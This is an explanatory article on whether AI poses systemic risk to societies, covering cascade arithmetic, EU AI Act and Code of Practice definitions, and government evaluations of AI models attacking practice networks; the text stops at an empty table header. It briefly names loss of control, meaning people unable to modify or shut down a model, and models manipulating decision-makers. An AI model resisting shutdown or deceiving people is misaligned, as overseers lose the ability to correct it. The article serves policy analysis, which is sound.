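# Is AI a systemic risk to societies? The arguments for and against

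## What makes a risk systemic rather than minor?

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through connections until a system many people depend on stops working. The term comes from finance, where economists used it for the danger that one bank's collapse would bring down others. Governments and researchers have since applied it to power grids, health services, supply chains and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

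People disagree about whether AI belongs on that list. Some officials and researchers hold that AI can already damage whole societies, or soon will, by breaching computer networks, speeding up conflict and eroding the facts that political opponents still agree on. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence agency, raised all three concerns in a speech at the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026. According to AsiaOne's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), she told the world to prepare for "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead" and described present uses of AI "to accelerate conflict, and drive mistrust". Others judge the risk modest because they think the harms may be frequent but stay local, existing institutions can absorb them, and people can repair the damage.

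### From banks to societies

A commercial bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at short notice and lends most of the money out for years. It keeps a fraction in cash, which is enough on an ordinary day. If many depositors doubt the bank and withdraw together, the cash runs out, even if the borrowers would all have repaid in the end. Such a run can ruin one bank, and it becomes systemic because banks also lend to one another and settle large payments through shared systems. A bank that cannot pay leaves its creditors short, and some of them may then be unable to pay their own creditors. Fear also spreads through these links, since depositors elsewhere may wonder whether their own bank lent to the failed one.

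In *Systemic Risk*, a survey published by the European Central Bank (ECB), De Bandt and Hartmann (2000) treat this domino effect as central to the concept. They use "contagion" only for the strong case, in which a previously sound institution fails because another one did. A bank that fails because of its own bad investments, without causing other failures, does not count, however large the loss.

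De Bandt and Hartmann quote two sceptics, Sheldon and Maurer, who in 1998 compared systemic risk to the Loch Ness monster because everyone could describe it but no one could prove they had met it. The financial crisis that began in August 2007 showed that systemic risk in finance was real, but no comparable event has settled the question for AI.

The crisis also produced an official definition. The governments of the G20, a group of large economies, asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) how to tell which institutions mattered to the whole system. The resulting *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines a disruption to financial services as systemic if it arises from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously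 hurt the real economy of jobs and production. A fall in share prices that makes people poorer does not meet this definition unless it also disrupts a financial service. Under the guidance, an institution's systemic importance depends on its size, whether others could take over its work, and how closely it is connected to the rest of the system. This importance is a matter of degree and changes with economic conditions, so a minor firm that could close without trouble in a good year may set off a wider loss of confidence in a bad one.

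The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, had by then extended the idea beyond finance. Its *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) defines a systemic risk as one that affects "the systems on which society depends", including health, transport and telecommunications. The project behind it studied natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety, but excluded financial markets. The definition specifies what is harmed but not how the harm spreads, so almost any big disaster could qualify.

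Ten years later, in *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich added that a risk is systemic when failures depend on one another, so that one local fault can set off a cascade in which each failure causes others. The possible damage then grows with the size of the network, and links between different networks, such as energy, water and communications, raise it further. Helbing names several trends that make systems less stable, including growing size, denser connections and the removal of spare capacity to save money. Each may look sensible to the people responsible for it. He quotes the British Academy's explanation of the financial crisis, that individual risks may rightly have looked small, "but the risk to the system as a whole was vast". This idea has since entered policy work, and the OECD's *Systemic Thinking for Policy Making* gives "network risk" as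 another name for systemic risk.

### Likelihood, size, spread and reversibility

People arguing about AI often conflate how likely a harm is, how large it is, how far it spreads and how hard it is to reverse. Ordinary cases show that a harm can rank high on one of these and low on another.

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). A similar toll is almost certain every year, and it exceeds that of most disasters. Yet the OECD chose car accidents as its example of a risk with "only an isolated impact on society". A crash in one town does not cause a crash in the next, and the road soon reopens. Because crashes are separate and frequent, governments can count them, compare countries and learn which measures work. The global death rate fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, while the world added more than a billion motor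 vehicles. An AI harm could likewise kill as many people as traffic does, and be just as serious, without being systemic.

The failure of the euro area's main payment system on 27 February 2025 was the reverse case. TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reconstructs the day. The system that settles securities trades crashed shortly after 8 in the morning, and the one that carries large payments between banks crashed about two hours later. Central bank staff at first blamed a shared database and ruled out switching to the backup, because they thought that would copy the error across. An emergency channel that needed manual entry carried a few dozen payments, on a network that handles hundreds of thousands a day. Technicians didn't find the cause, a single defective piece of hardware, until the afternoon. They then moved operations to the backup,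 and settlement resumed at 6 in the evening.

The harm was mostly late payments. More than 15,000 Greeks, most of them elderly and poor, waited for welfare payments, and many Austrians waited for salaries and pensions. No deaths were reported. The event was still systemic, because one broken part stopped a service that banks in 20 countries relied on. It also came close to doing more harm, because the next day was payday for many public workers and pensioners. If the fault had lasted, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers with money that had not arrived. The hardware fault would then have become a problem of trust between banks, which is how a financial cascade starts. The same payment system failed twice more in the summer of 2026, about a week apart, and the ECB traced both failures to one software update, according to The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second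 outage in a week* (2026).

A disaster's size depends on the unit used to measure it. Hurricane Andrew killed 38 people in the United States and the Bahamas in 1992 and cost close to $30 billion. A year earlier, Tropical Cyclone Gorky had killed 138,000 people in Bangladesh but caused only modest insured losses. The OECD, which compares the two, adds that scale relative to the victim also matters. Floods in Poland in 1997 cost nearly $3 billion, a middling sum for a disaster but 3% of the country's annual output.

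Reversibility can differ between individuals and the systems they rely on. Nobody can reverse a death, but a transport system recovers from a fatal crash within hours. It may be harder to get a currency or an election working again after people have stopped trusting it, even if nobody has died.

Risk analysts often multiply a harm's likelihood by its size to get the expected harm. The calculation is useful, but it treats a thousand certain deaths every year as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a million deaths. Hospitals and insurers can plan for a steady thousand, but a million at once would overwhelm them. De Bandt and Hartmann similarly note that people may worry less about financial crises because they are rare, even though the consequences can be very severe.

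### The arithmetic of a cascade

Whether a failure stays small depends to a great extent on one number. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure causes R others on average, those cause R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the expected total, counting the initial failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

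The total is 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. Damage therefore grows faster as R approaches 1, and a system can move a long way towards that threshold while its typical failures remain unremarkable. Epidemiologists use the same formula. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) applies it to animal diseases that jump to humans but spread poorly between people.

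At R = 1 the sum has no limit, so the average cascade size is unbounded, even though every cascade eventually ends by chance. When R is above 1, a cascade either dies out early by chance or keeps growing until too few things are left to break. Arinaminpathy and McLean give the chance that it dies out early as 1/Rⁿ, where n is the number of cases at the start. With R = 2, that chance is one half for one starting case but about 3% for five, so a cascade that starts in several places is much less likely to die out by chance.

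Engineers describe blackouts in similar terms. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) models a blackout as a process in which the failure of one element brings down b others that depend on it. In the simplest version, the critical point is an average b of 1. Some researchers, including Benjamin Carreras, have conjectured that power grids move towards that point on their own, though the mechanism remains unclear.

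Measurements from one real grid are well below it. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 10,942 automatic transmission line outages recorded over 14 years by a large North American utility. It grouped successive outages less than an hour apart into one cascade. This gave 6,687 cascades, 84% of which never went beyond the initial outages. Each outage led to 0.28 more on average, which by the formula above makes about 1.4 outages in total for each initial one.

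The average combines very different figures for cascades without bad weather (0.13) and weather-related ones (0.55). The higher figure raises the expected total from about 1.15 to 2.2. The same equipment was much more prone to cascades when it was already under strain. However, the researchers caution that part of the difference may be an artefact, because a storm can knock down several lines independently within the hour, and a method that sorts outages by time will count them as a cascade.

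Banking researchers also have trouble telling contagion from a shared cause. De Bandt and Hartmann found that many tests for contagion between banks had not ruled out a shared cause, such as a recession that weakened all the banks together. The distinction matters because an emergency loan to one bank can stop contagion early, whereas a common shock calls for support to the whole market. Software can also fail from a shared cause. In a correlated failure, many systems break together because they contain the same flaw, without one having to infect another.

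The formula also assumes that R stays constant, but in real cascades it changes. Helbing argues that a cascade can become more likely to grow as it gets larger, because it destroys the resources needed for recovery. He concludes that effort should go into stopping cascades at the very beginning, when they may not yet look threatening. In epidemics, size can also slow the spread. Arinaminpathy and McLean note that large outbreaks run short of people to infect and prompt the public and the authorities to take precautions. Estimating which effect would dominate after an AI-assisted attack requires data, and there is no 14-year log of such attacks to draw on.

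### Neighbouring terms

People confuse "systemic" with "systematic", even in finance. A systematic shock hits everything at once, as a recession or a jump in inflation does, so an investor cannot avoid it by spreading money across many firms. If AI lowered wages across an entire economy, that would be a systematic effect. A systemic event may begin with a single firm, as it would if attackers used AI to disable one payment processor and shops across a country could no longer take cards.

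A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, whether or not the harm spreads through a system. Gorky's death toll alone made it a catastrophe, whether or not one failure had caused the next. At Doha, Metreweli spoke of "potentially catastrophic risks", which describes the size of the harm. Her forecast of broad disruption is closer to a systemic claim.

An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A systemic failure can be far less severe. For example, a country that lost electricity for two weeks would suffer terribly and then rebuild. Someone who thinks AI will never endanger the species can therefore still regard it as a systemic risk, and doubts about extinction are not evidence that power grids are safe. European Union law also uses "systemic risk" in a narrower sense, tied to the most capable AI models.

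### General-purpose models and agents

A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text, computer code and often images, and can do many kinds of task. Training sets billions of internal numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds. Training a model costs far more than copying it, so a developer typically builds one model and lets many businesses put it into their products. The model that answers customers' questions for a bank may also write software for an airline. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access, so they can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Others publish the weights, and then anyone with suitable computers can run a copy that the developer cannot recall.

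An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop instead of stopping after one answer. A person sets a goal, and the model produces an instruction, such as a command to run or a web page to open. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which produces the next instruction. The loop can run for hours with little human direction, and one person can run many copies in parallel.

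AI can contribute to a systemic failure in two ways. First, the AI itself can fail. If thousands of organisations build on the same model, an outage or a hidden flaw can affect them all. The criteria that the IMF, BIS and FSB devised for banks apply fairly well here. For example, a hospital that can switch to another supplier within the hour is much less exposed than one that cannot. Second, somebody can use an AI agent to attack a network, a rival state or a public debate, even if the target contains no AI. Most of the argument about cyber defences, conflict and shared facts concerns this second kind of risk. Speed matters here because changes in tightly connected systems can happen faster than people can react, as Helbing observed in 2013, well before such agents existed.

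### What the two sides disagree about

People who consider AI a modest risk point out that its familiar harms, such as fraud, faulty advice and faked images, mostly affect one person or one firm at a time. Banks refund some victims, companies restore their files from backups, and courts and regulators deal with part of the rest. Systems also fail regularly for reasons unrelated to AI, and societies tolerate it. After the 2025 payment failure, Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told reporters that a payment system that never fails might be impossible to build, or might cost more than a delay of a few hours does. Those who see the risk as modest also consider road safety an encouraging precedent, since the death rate fell while the number of vehicles rose sharply.

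People who argue that AI is a systemic risk point to how the risk is changing. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about frontier models. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes their view that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". Metreweli's warning was also largely about the future. Such officials may know of attacks that the public does not, but they also have a duty to warn early, and outsiders cannot check what they have seen. Their warnings are therefore a good reason to examine the evidence closely, but a poor substitute for it.

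These positions can both be correct, because one may rest on measurements of the harm AI does now and the other on a forecast of the harm it could soon do. In the terms used above, a society where R is 0.5 will see small incidents and quick repairs, and an observer who calls the damage modest will be right. If new tools then push R to 0.9, the same initial failure does five times the damage, and there would have been little sign of this in the earlier record.

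People who agree about the present still disagree about whether defenders will gain as much from AI as attackers, and about how well backups and institutions would hold up under repeated shocks. Some also suspect that many moderate harms could together cause a breakdown that none would cause alone. Both sides can argue in ways that are hard to refute. A count of past incidents cannot disprove a forecast about better tools, and no record of incidents could contradict a warning without a mechanism or date.

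### Four tests

Each alleged danger is easier to check when broken into parts. Capability is whether AI can do the harmful thing against targets as well defended as real ones, which is a stricter test than success in a demonstration. Access is who can get that capability, at what cost, and whether the developer can withdraw it. Spread, which R describes, is whether a success against one target carries over to others and whether anything else can do the work of the part that failed. Recovery is how long essential functions stay down and whether some of the loss is permanent.

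A risk must be serious on all four criteria before it can reasonably be called systemic. A fraudster who clones a voice to trick a pensioner has tools that work and are cheap, so capability and access are not in doubt, and this kind of fraud may have very many victims. But its spread is modest, because one victim's loss does not cause the next and the bank keeps operating normally.

The evidence for each test differs from one danger to another. Researchers can measure a model's cyber capability by testing it on a practice network. They can't run the same international crisis with and without AI, so claims about conflict lean more on simulations and history. For shared facts, access is hardly in question because almost anyone can generate a convincing fake. It is harder to find out whether false beliefs spread further than before and whether trust returns afterwards. For payment systems, the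 spread is already documented from February 2025, but it is still unclear whether an attacker using AI could get into such a system and keep it down past a payday.

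## How do laws and official reports classify AI risks?

Official documents use "systemic risk" for AI in several ways, none of which quite matches the term's meaning in finance. The European Union (EU) applies it to the most capable models, which gives the companies behind them extra legal duties. The EU's law on online platforms uses the term for harms such as illegal content. A report by an international group of scientists reserves it for effects on jobs and human autonomy. The same attack on a hospital can therefore count as a systemic risk in one document but not in another.

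### The EU definition, clause by clause

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definitions, including systemic risk in point 65.

The definition first requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Point 64 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A danger that less advanced models already pose, such as a cloned voice in a telephone scam, therefore falls outside the definition, however many victims it has. The standard is also relative, so an old model no longer meets it once a new model overtakes it by a wide margin, even though the old model's capabilities haven't changed.

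The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. The definition includes this condition because the EU's power to pass such a law rests largely on a treaty article about its single market. The impact can come from the models' reach alone, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Regulators therefore do not have to wait for harm to occur.

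The last condition is that the impact "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the developer of a model, through the firms that build products on it, to the people who use those products. This condition comes closest to the economists' idea of spread. It clearly covers correlated failures in products that share a flawed model, but it is harder to apply when criminals use one model against organisations that use no AI. One possible reading is that the dangerous capability travels down the chain to anyone who can buy access.

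EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the drafters' purposes and help courts to interpret the rules. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes Recital 110 of the AI Act in full. The recital's long list of examples includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content. It ends with the risk of a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community. The drafters therefore treated cascades as one example of systemic risk among many.

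The European Commission's plain-language explanation describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. This meaning is closer to catastrophic risk, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that it differs from the one used in finance. They adopt it because they expect the EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law, to set a precedent for other countries.

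### The computing threshold

Holistic AI's *Article 51* page reproduces the rule for deciding which models the definition covers. A model qualifies if technical evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. To avoid a long argument over every model, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication).

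A specialised chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ such operations per second would take about 800 years to reach the threshold alone, while 10,000 of these chips would take 29 days. The threshold therefore excludes hobbyists and most universities, but a company with a large data centre can cross it within weeks. The count includes the operations used for initial training, later fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

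The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can operate. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A model can therefore enter the category because it is widely available to businesses, even if its training took comparatively little computing power.

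The company that places a model on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must report the model promptly. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, the deadline is two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will, so the duty can begin during training.

A provider can challenge the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then decides whether the evidence is good enough (EY, 2025). Under the Commission's guidelines, the challenge must be based on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). That favours evidence such as poor results in demanding tests over a clean record since release. If the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic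 risk, the provider can also ask for a reassessment later.

Once a model is in the category, Article 55 requires its provider to test it, including by deliberately trying to provoke unwanted behaviour. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. These duties add to the documentation the Act requires for general-purpose models more widely.

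Regulators have been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

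Lawmakers amended the Act that summer but did not change the definition or the threshold. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mainly gives companies more time to comply with separate rules on "high-risk" AI systems. Those rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the amendments did not suspend or defer the existing duties on general-purpose models.

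### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the practical detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Code's safety chapter (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists four risks that every signatory must assess.

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks arise when a model makes such attacks or accidents easier or more damaging, for example by lowering the skill that an attacker needs.
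- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence covers large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, that a model helps someone to carry out.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion or deception, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

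The list is a minimum, and providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, according to a summary of the Code by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Providers estimate how likely and severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they strengthen the safeguards and repeat the process.

The Code separates essential characteristics of a systemic risk from contributing ones to help providers judge what else belongs on the list. The essential characteristics, which restate Article 3(65), are a link to high-impact capabilities, a significant market impact and propagation at scale. The six contributing characteristics include the speed of the harm, how hard it is to reverse, and whether it can set off a chain reaction. A chain reaction is central to the economists' concept of systemic risk, but under the Code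 it strengthens the case for calling a risk systemic without being required.

The Code sets stricter requirements for testing. Evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, because a weak test would make the model look safer than it is. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one that has already passed or the provider searches early and finds nobody qualified.

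Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity through a further legal act, and such codes have "limited legal effect", according to the recitals. Providers can use a code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but doing so creates no legal presumption in their favour.

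### Where conflict falls

Metreweli's speech in Doha covered cyber disruption, conflict and mistrust. The Code has an entry for cyber offence, and its entry for harmful manipulation partly covers mistrust, but it has no entry for conflict.

Part of the explanation is that Article 2(3) of the Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Recital 24 gives legal reasons for the exemption. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the recital describes international law as a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force.

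The exemption applies to systems, meaning finished tools. If a defence ministry builds an exclusively military targeting tool on a general-purpose model that a company offers to the public, the tool is outside the Act, but the company still has its ordinary duties for the model. The Code's categories also cover some of the ways AI could lead to war. A model that helped to design a chemical weapon would fall under the weapons category, and one that deceived a head of government during a crisis could fall under harmful manipulation. No category covers the possibility of two armed forces using AI and reacting to each other faster than their leaders can think.

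Researchers outside government have been less constrained. Uuk and colleagues have one category for security, which includes arms races and geopolitical instability, and another for AI's effects on nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The gap in EU law exists because the EU's powers are limited, so it is not evidence that the EU considers the danger small.

### Platforms, scientists and risk registers

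The EU had already used the term "systemic risk" in its Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms and search engines. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must assess systemic risks at least once a year. Article 34 groups these risks into four categories: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm related to gender-based violence, public health, children and people's well-being.

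The Digital Services Act covers a service because of its size, and its risk categories mostly describe what people see and do on the service. The AI Act starts from what a model can do, even if few people use it. Both laws apply when a very large platform has an AI system built in. Under the 2026 amendments, the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act is the starting point for examining the AI system, and the Commission supervises both. A campaign of fabricated videos could therefore fall under the AI Act for the model's developer and under the Digital Services Act for the platform that spreads the videos.

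The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main international scientific assessment, classifies risks differently, dividing them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It drew on more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The malicious use category has chapters on cyberattacks, manipulation, and biological and chemical risks, while loss of control comes under malfunctions. The systemic category has two chapters, on labour markets and on human autonomy.

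Almost all the risks that the Code calls systemic thus fall outside the category that Bengio and colleagues call systemic. This is because Bengio and colleagues sort risks first by cause. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes their misuse category as covering the intentional use of AI to do harm. An AI-assisted attack meant only to extort money can still stop a service that a whole region needs. Under a classification by intent, that attack counts as misuse however far the damage spreads, so the label is not evidence that the damage would be minor.

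The 2026 edition is also narrower than the 2025 edition, which had a chapter on market concentration and single points of failure, the topic closest to what economists mean by systemic risk. The 2026 edition no longer has that chapter and concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves broader concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel.

Uuk and colleagues tried to map what academics mean by "systemic risk" from AI. They searched three databases, found 1,452 documents after removing duplicates, and kept 86 after screening. From these they drew 13 categories of risk, including democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, information, security and warfare. They also listed 50 causes or contributing factors. Several of these describe well how a systemic failure works: reliance on a few dominant models, dependence on particular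 suppliers, and connections through which a fault in one part of a network can affect the rest.

The list of risks is broad partly because the team searched for "catastrophic", "existential" and "societal" risk as well as "systemic" risk, and so gathered literature about very large harms of every kind. Many of the documents had not been peer reviewed, and the team based this first version on a rapid reading. They also took no position on whether any of the risks was plausible. The 13 categories are evidence of what academics worry about, so someone who thinks AI is a modest risk could still accept the whole list as a description of the literature.

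Governments that plan for emergencies tend to rank events by score, as Britain does in its National Risk Register. For each entry, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but believable version of the event. They score its likelihood from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%), over two years for a malicious act and over five for an accident or natural hazard. They also rate its impact on a five-point scale from minor to catastrophic, taking into account deaths, economic cost and disruption to essential services.

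The register includes a cyberattack on the health and social care system. Officials assess the attack regardless of the tools used, which suits planners because they must keep patients alive either way. But the likelihood bands are wide. One runs from 5% to 25%, so the score would not change if AI tripled the likelihood of an attack from 6% to 18%. The 2023 edition mentioned AI itself among "chronic" risks, slower pressures that officials described but did not place on the matrix. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks to a separate document. The matrix therefore doesn't show how much AI contributes to the rating for an attack on hospitals.

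### One attack, eight answers

In a hypothetical attack, criminals direct an AI agent to break into a company that supplies patient-record software. They use this access to lock the records of several hospitals, which close their emergency departments for nine days. Ambulances have to drive further, and one patient dies on the way. The hospitals then restore their records and reopen. None of the hospitals used AI in the affected systems.

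| Scheme | Where the attack falls | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Systemic risk in the EU sense, if the agent ran on a model in that category | The model's capabilities, training computation or designation |
| EU AI Act, rules for AI systems | Probably in no special category | The purpose of the AI system |
| Code of Practice | Cyber offence | Help from a covered model in a large, sophisticated attack |
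| Digital Services Act | Outside the list, unless related illegal or harmful content spreads on a very large platform | The size of the platform and the type of harm |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, in the chapter on cyberattacks | Someone intended harm |
| Uuk and colleagues | Security, most naturally | The kind of harm |
| National Risk Register | Cyberattack on health and social care | The scenario, with scores for likelihood and impact |
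| Systemic risk in the economists' sense | Systemic if the failure spreads and other hospitals cannot take the patients | Connections and spare capacity |

The row on AI systems refers to the part of the Act that most businesses encounter first. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure is high-risk because its failure could endanger lives. The high-risk rules would apply if a hospital's own AI safety equipment failed. The criminals' agent is not a safety component, and hacking is not one of the nine practices the Act prohibits, although it is a crime under other laws.

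The same attack, with the same nine-day hospital closures, would involve no systemic risk in the EU sense if the agent ran on a model that fell below the computing threshold, lacked frontier capabilities and had not been designated as posing systemic risk.

The deadlines for reporting the attack also vary. Signatories of the Code have two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The two-day limit probably would not apply, because the hospitals reopened and the disruption was therefore not irreversible. By the same reasoning, it would not have applied to the euro payment failure of February 2025, even if an AI model had caused it, because settlement resumed the same evening. The Code's strictest deadline is therefore poorly suited to systemic failures that engineers soon repair.

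Every deadline starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. A company that sells access through its own servers may find traces of the attack in its records. If the criminals downloaded a model and ran it themselves, the developer might never find out.

### Criticisms and the drafters' reasons

The definition is partly circular. *Recital 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu assumes that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and concludes that a model with such capabilities should count as presenting systemic risks. The classification does not depend on whether hospitals have working backups, although backups may determine how much damage an attack does. Financial regulators, by contrast, start with an institution's place in its network.

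The Code partly corrects this at a later stage. Its list of factors that can create systemic risk includes the balance between attackers and defenders and how vulnerable the environment is where a model might do harm. Article 3(2) also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. A provider may therefore conclude, after a proper assessment, that a model in the category poses an acceptable risk. The first step is still weak because it can include a capable model that is unlikely to cause a cascade and miss a less capable one that a vital service depends on.

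The Act also leaves several terms vague, giving no numbers for "significant", "at scale" or "the society as a whole". Providers must decide for themselves which risks to assess beyond the four specified in the Code, so they have a financial reason to read these terms narrowly. A very broad reading would also have drawbacks, because developers would spend money assessing remote dangers and some useful models might reach the market late or not at all. The drafters could not list the technology's future abilities, and open wording lets regulators deal with new dangers without a new law. The four specified risks provide some of the certainty that the definition lacks.

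CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank that studies regulation, raises a more technical objection to the threshold. The Act's original approach was technologically neutral, with rules that depended on how people used a system, and CERRE argues that a threshold based on a single quantity departs significantly from that approach. The relation between the computation used to train a model and what the model can do keeps changing. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after four years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a sixteenth of the operations, about 6 × 10²³. The presumption would not apply to the newer model, although it would be equally capable.

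Another difficulty, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that the threshold counts only the computing power used to build a model, not the power it uses later to work on an answer. Developers now improve models partly by letting them use more computing power at that later stage. Two people could therefore get very different abilities from the same model by running it with very different amounts of computing power.

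Recital 111 treats computation as only an approximation, describing it as one relevant indicator and acknowledging that people may understand a model's full abilities only after its release. A computing threshold is useful because the developer can calculate the figure before then. Tests of capability take longer, and a poor test can miss an ability that users later discover. The recital also calls for regulators to adjust the threshold as methods and hardware improve, and to supplement it with tests. More than two years after the Act entered into force, the threshold is still 10²⁵. The Commission can designate capable models below it, but only if it learns about them.

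The phrase "model with systemic risk" is also easy to misunderstand. Under the Act, a model gets this label when investigating how much damage it could do becomes compulsory, but the phrase sounds like the result of such an investigation. Campaigners therefore overstate their case if they cite the label as proof that a model endangers society, as do companies that cite its absence as proof of safety.

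## How close is AI to defeating cyber defences?

Cyber offence is the easiest of the alleged dangers to measure, because researchers can let a model attack a practice network and count how often it takes control. By December 2026 two OpenAI models could take control of a well-protected network without human help, and the better one typically needed $168 of computing. But nobody was guarding that network. Nearly all the AI-assisted attacks British officials have seen also used weaknesses the victims could have fixed beforehand.

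### How an attack works

An attacker usually begins by finding out which of the target's computers can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who its employees are. The attacker then gets into one machine, perhaps with a stolen password or through a software flaw. That machine is seldom the valuable one, so the attacker usually has to gain more permissions and move to other machines before reaching the records or controls that matter, and only then steals data, locks files for ransom or switches something off. Defenders can stop the attack at any of these steps, so a single flaw rarely compromises a whole company.

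Software makers fix a known flaw by issuing a patch, which protects only the customers who install it. A zero-day flaw is one the maker doesn't yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. Even a careful organisation cannot patch a zero-day, but many attackers don't need one. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, as Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

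The research group Epoch AI also distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), because an attacker who has found a weakness must still work out how to use it to control the machine. Both tasks used to require scarce experts, but an AI agent can now attempt either. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing what they want.

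The cost of an attack matters as much as its quality. An attack pays when p × V > C, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of a successful attack and C is the cost of each attempt. Suppose a break-in is worth $20,000 to a criminal. If a tailored attack takes $10,000 of skilled labour, the criminal must succeed more than half the time to make a profit. If an AI agent does the work for $168, one success in 119 attempts is enough. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the general argument that agents undermine defenders' long-held assumption that nobody could afford tailored attacks on thousands of targets. Many small organisations have been safe mainly because attacking them wasn't worth the cost.

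### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked AI models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them in 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

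A real break-in involves many such tasks in sequence. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to fully compromise, and estimated that people would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps. The table also covers Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, and Zero Energy, the hardest network AISI has built.

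| Published | Practice network | Model | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
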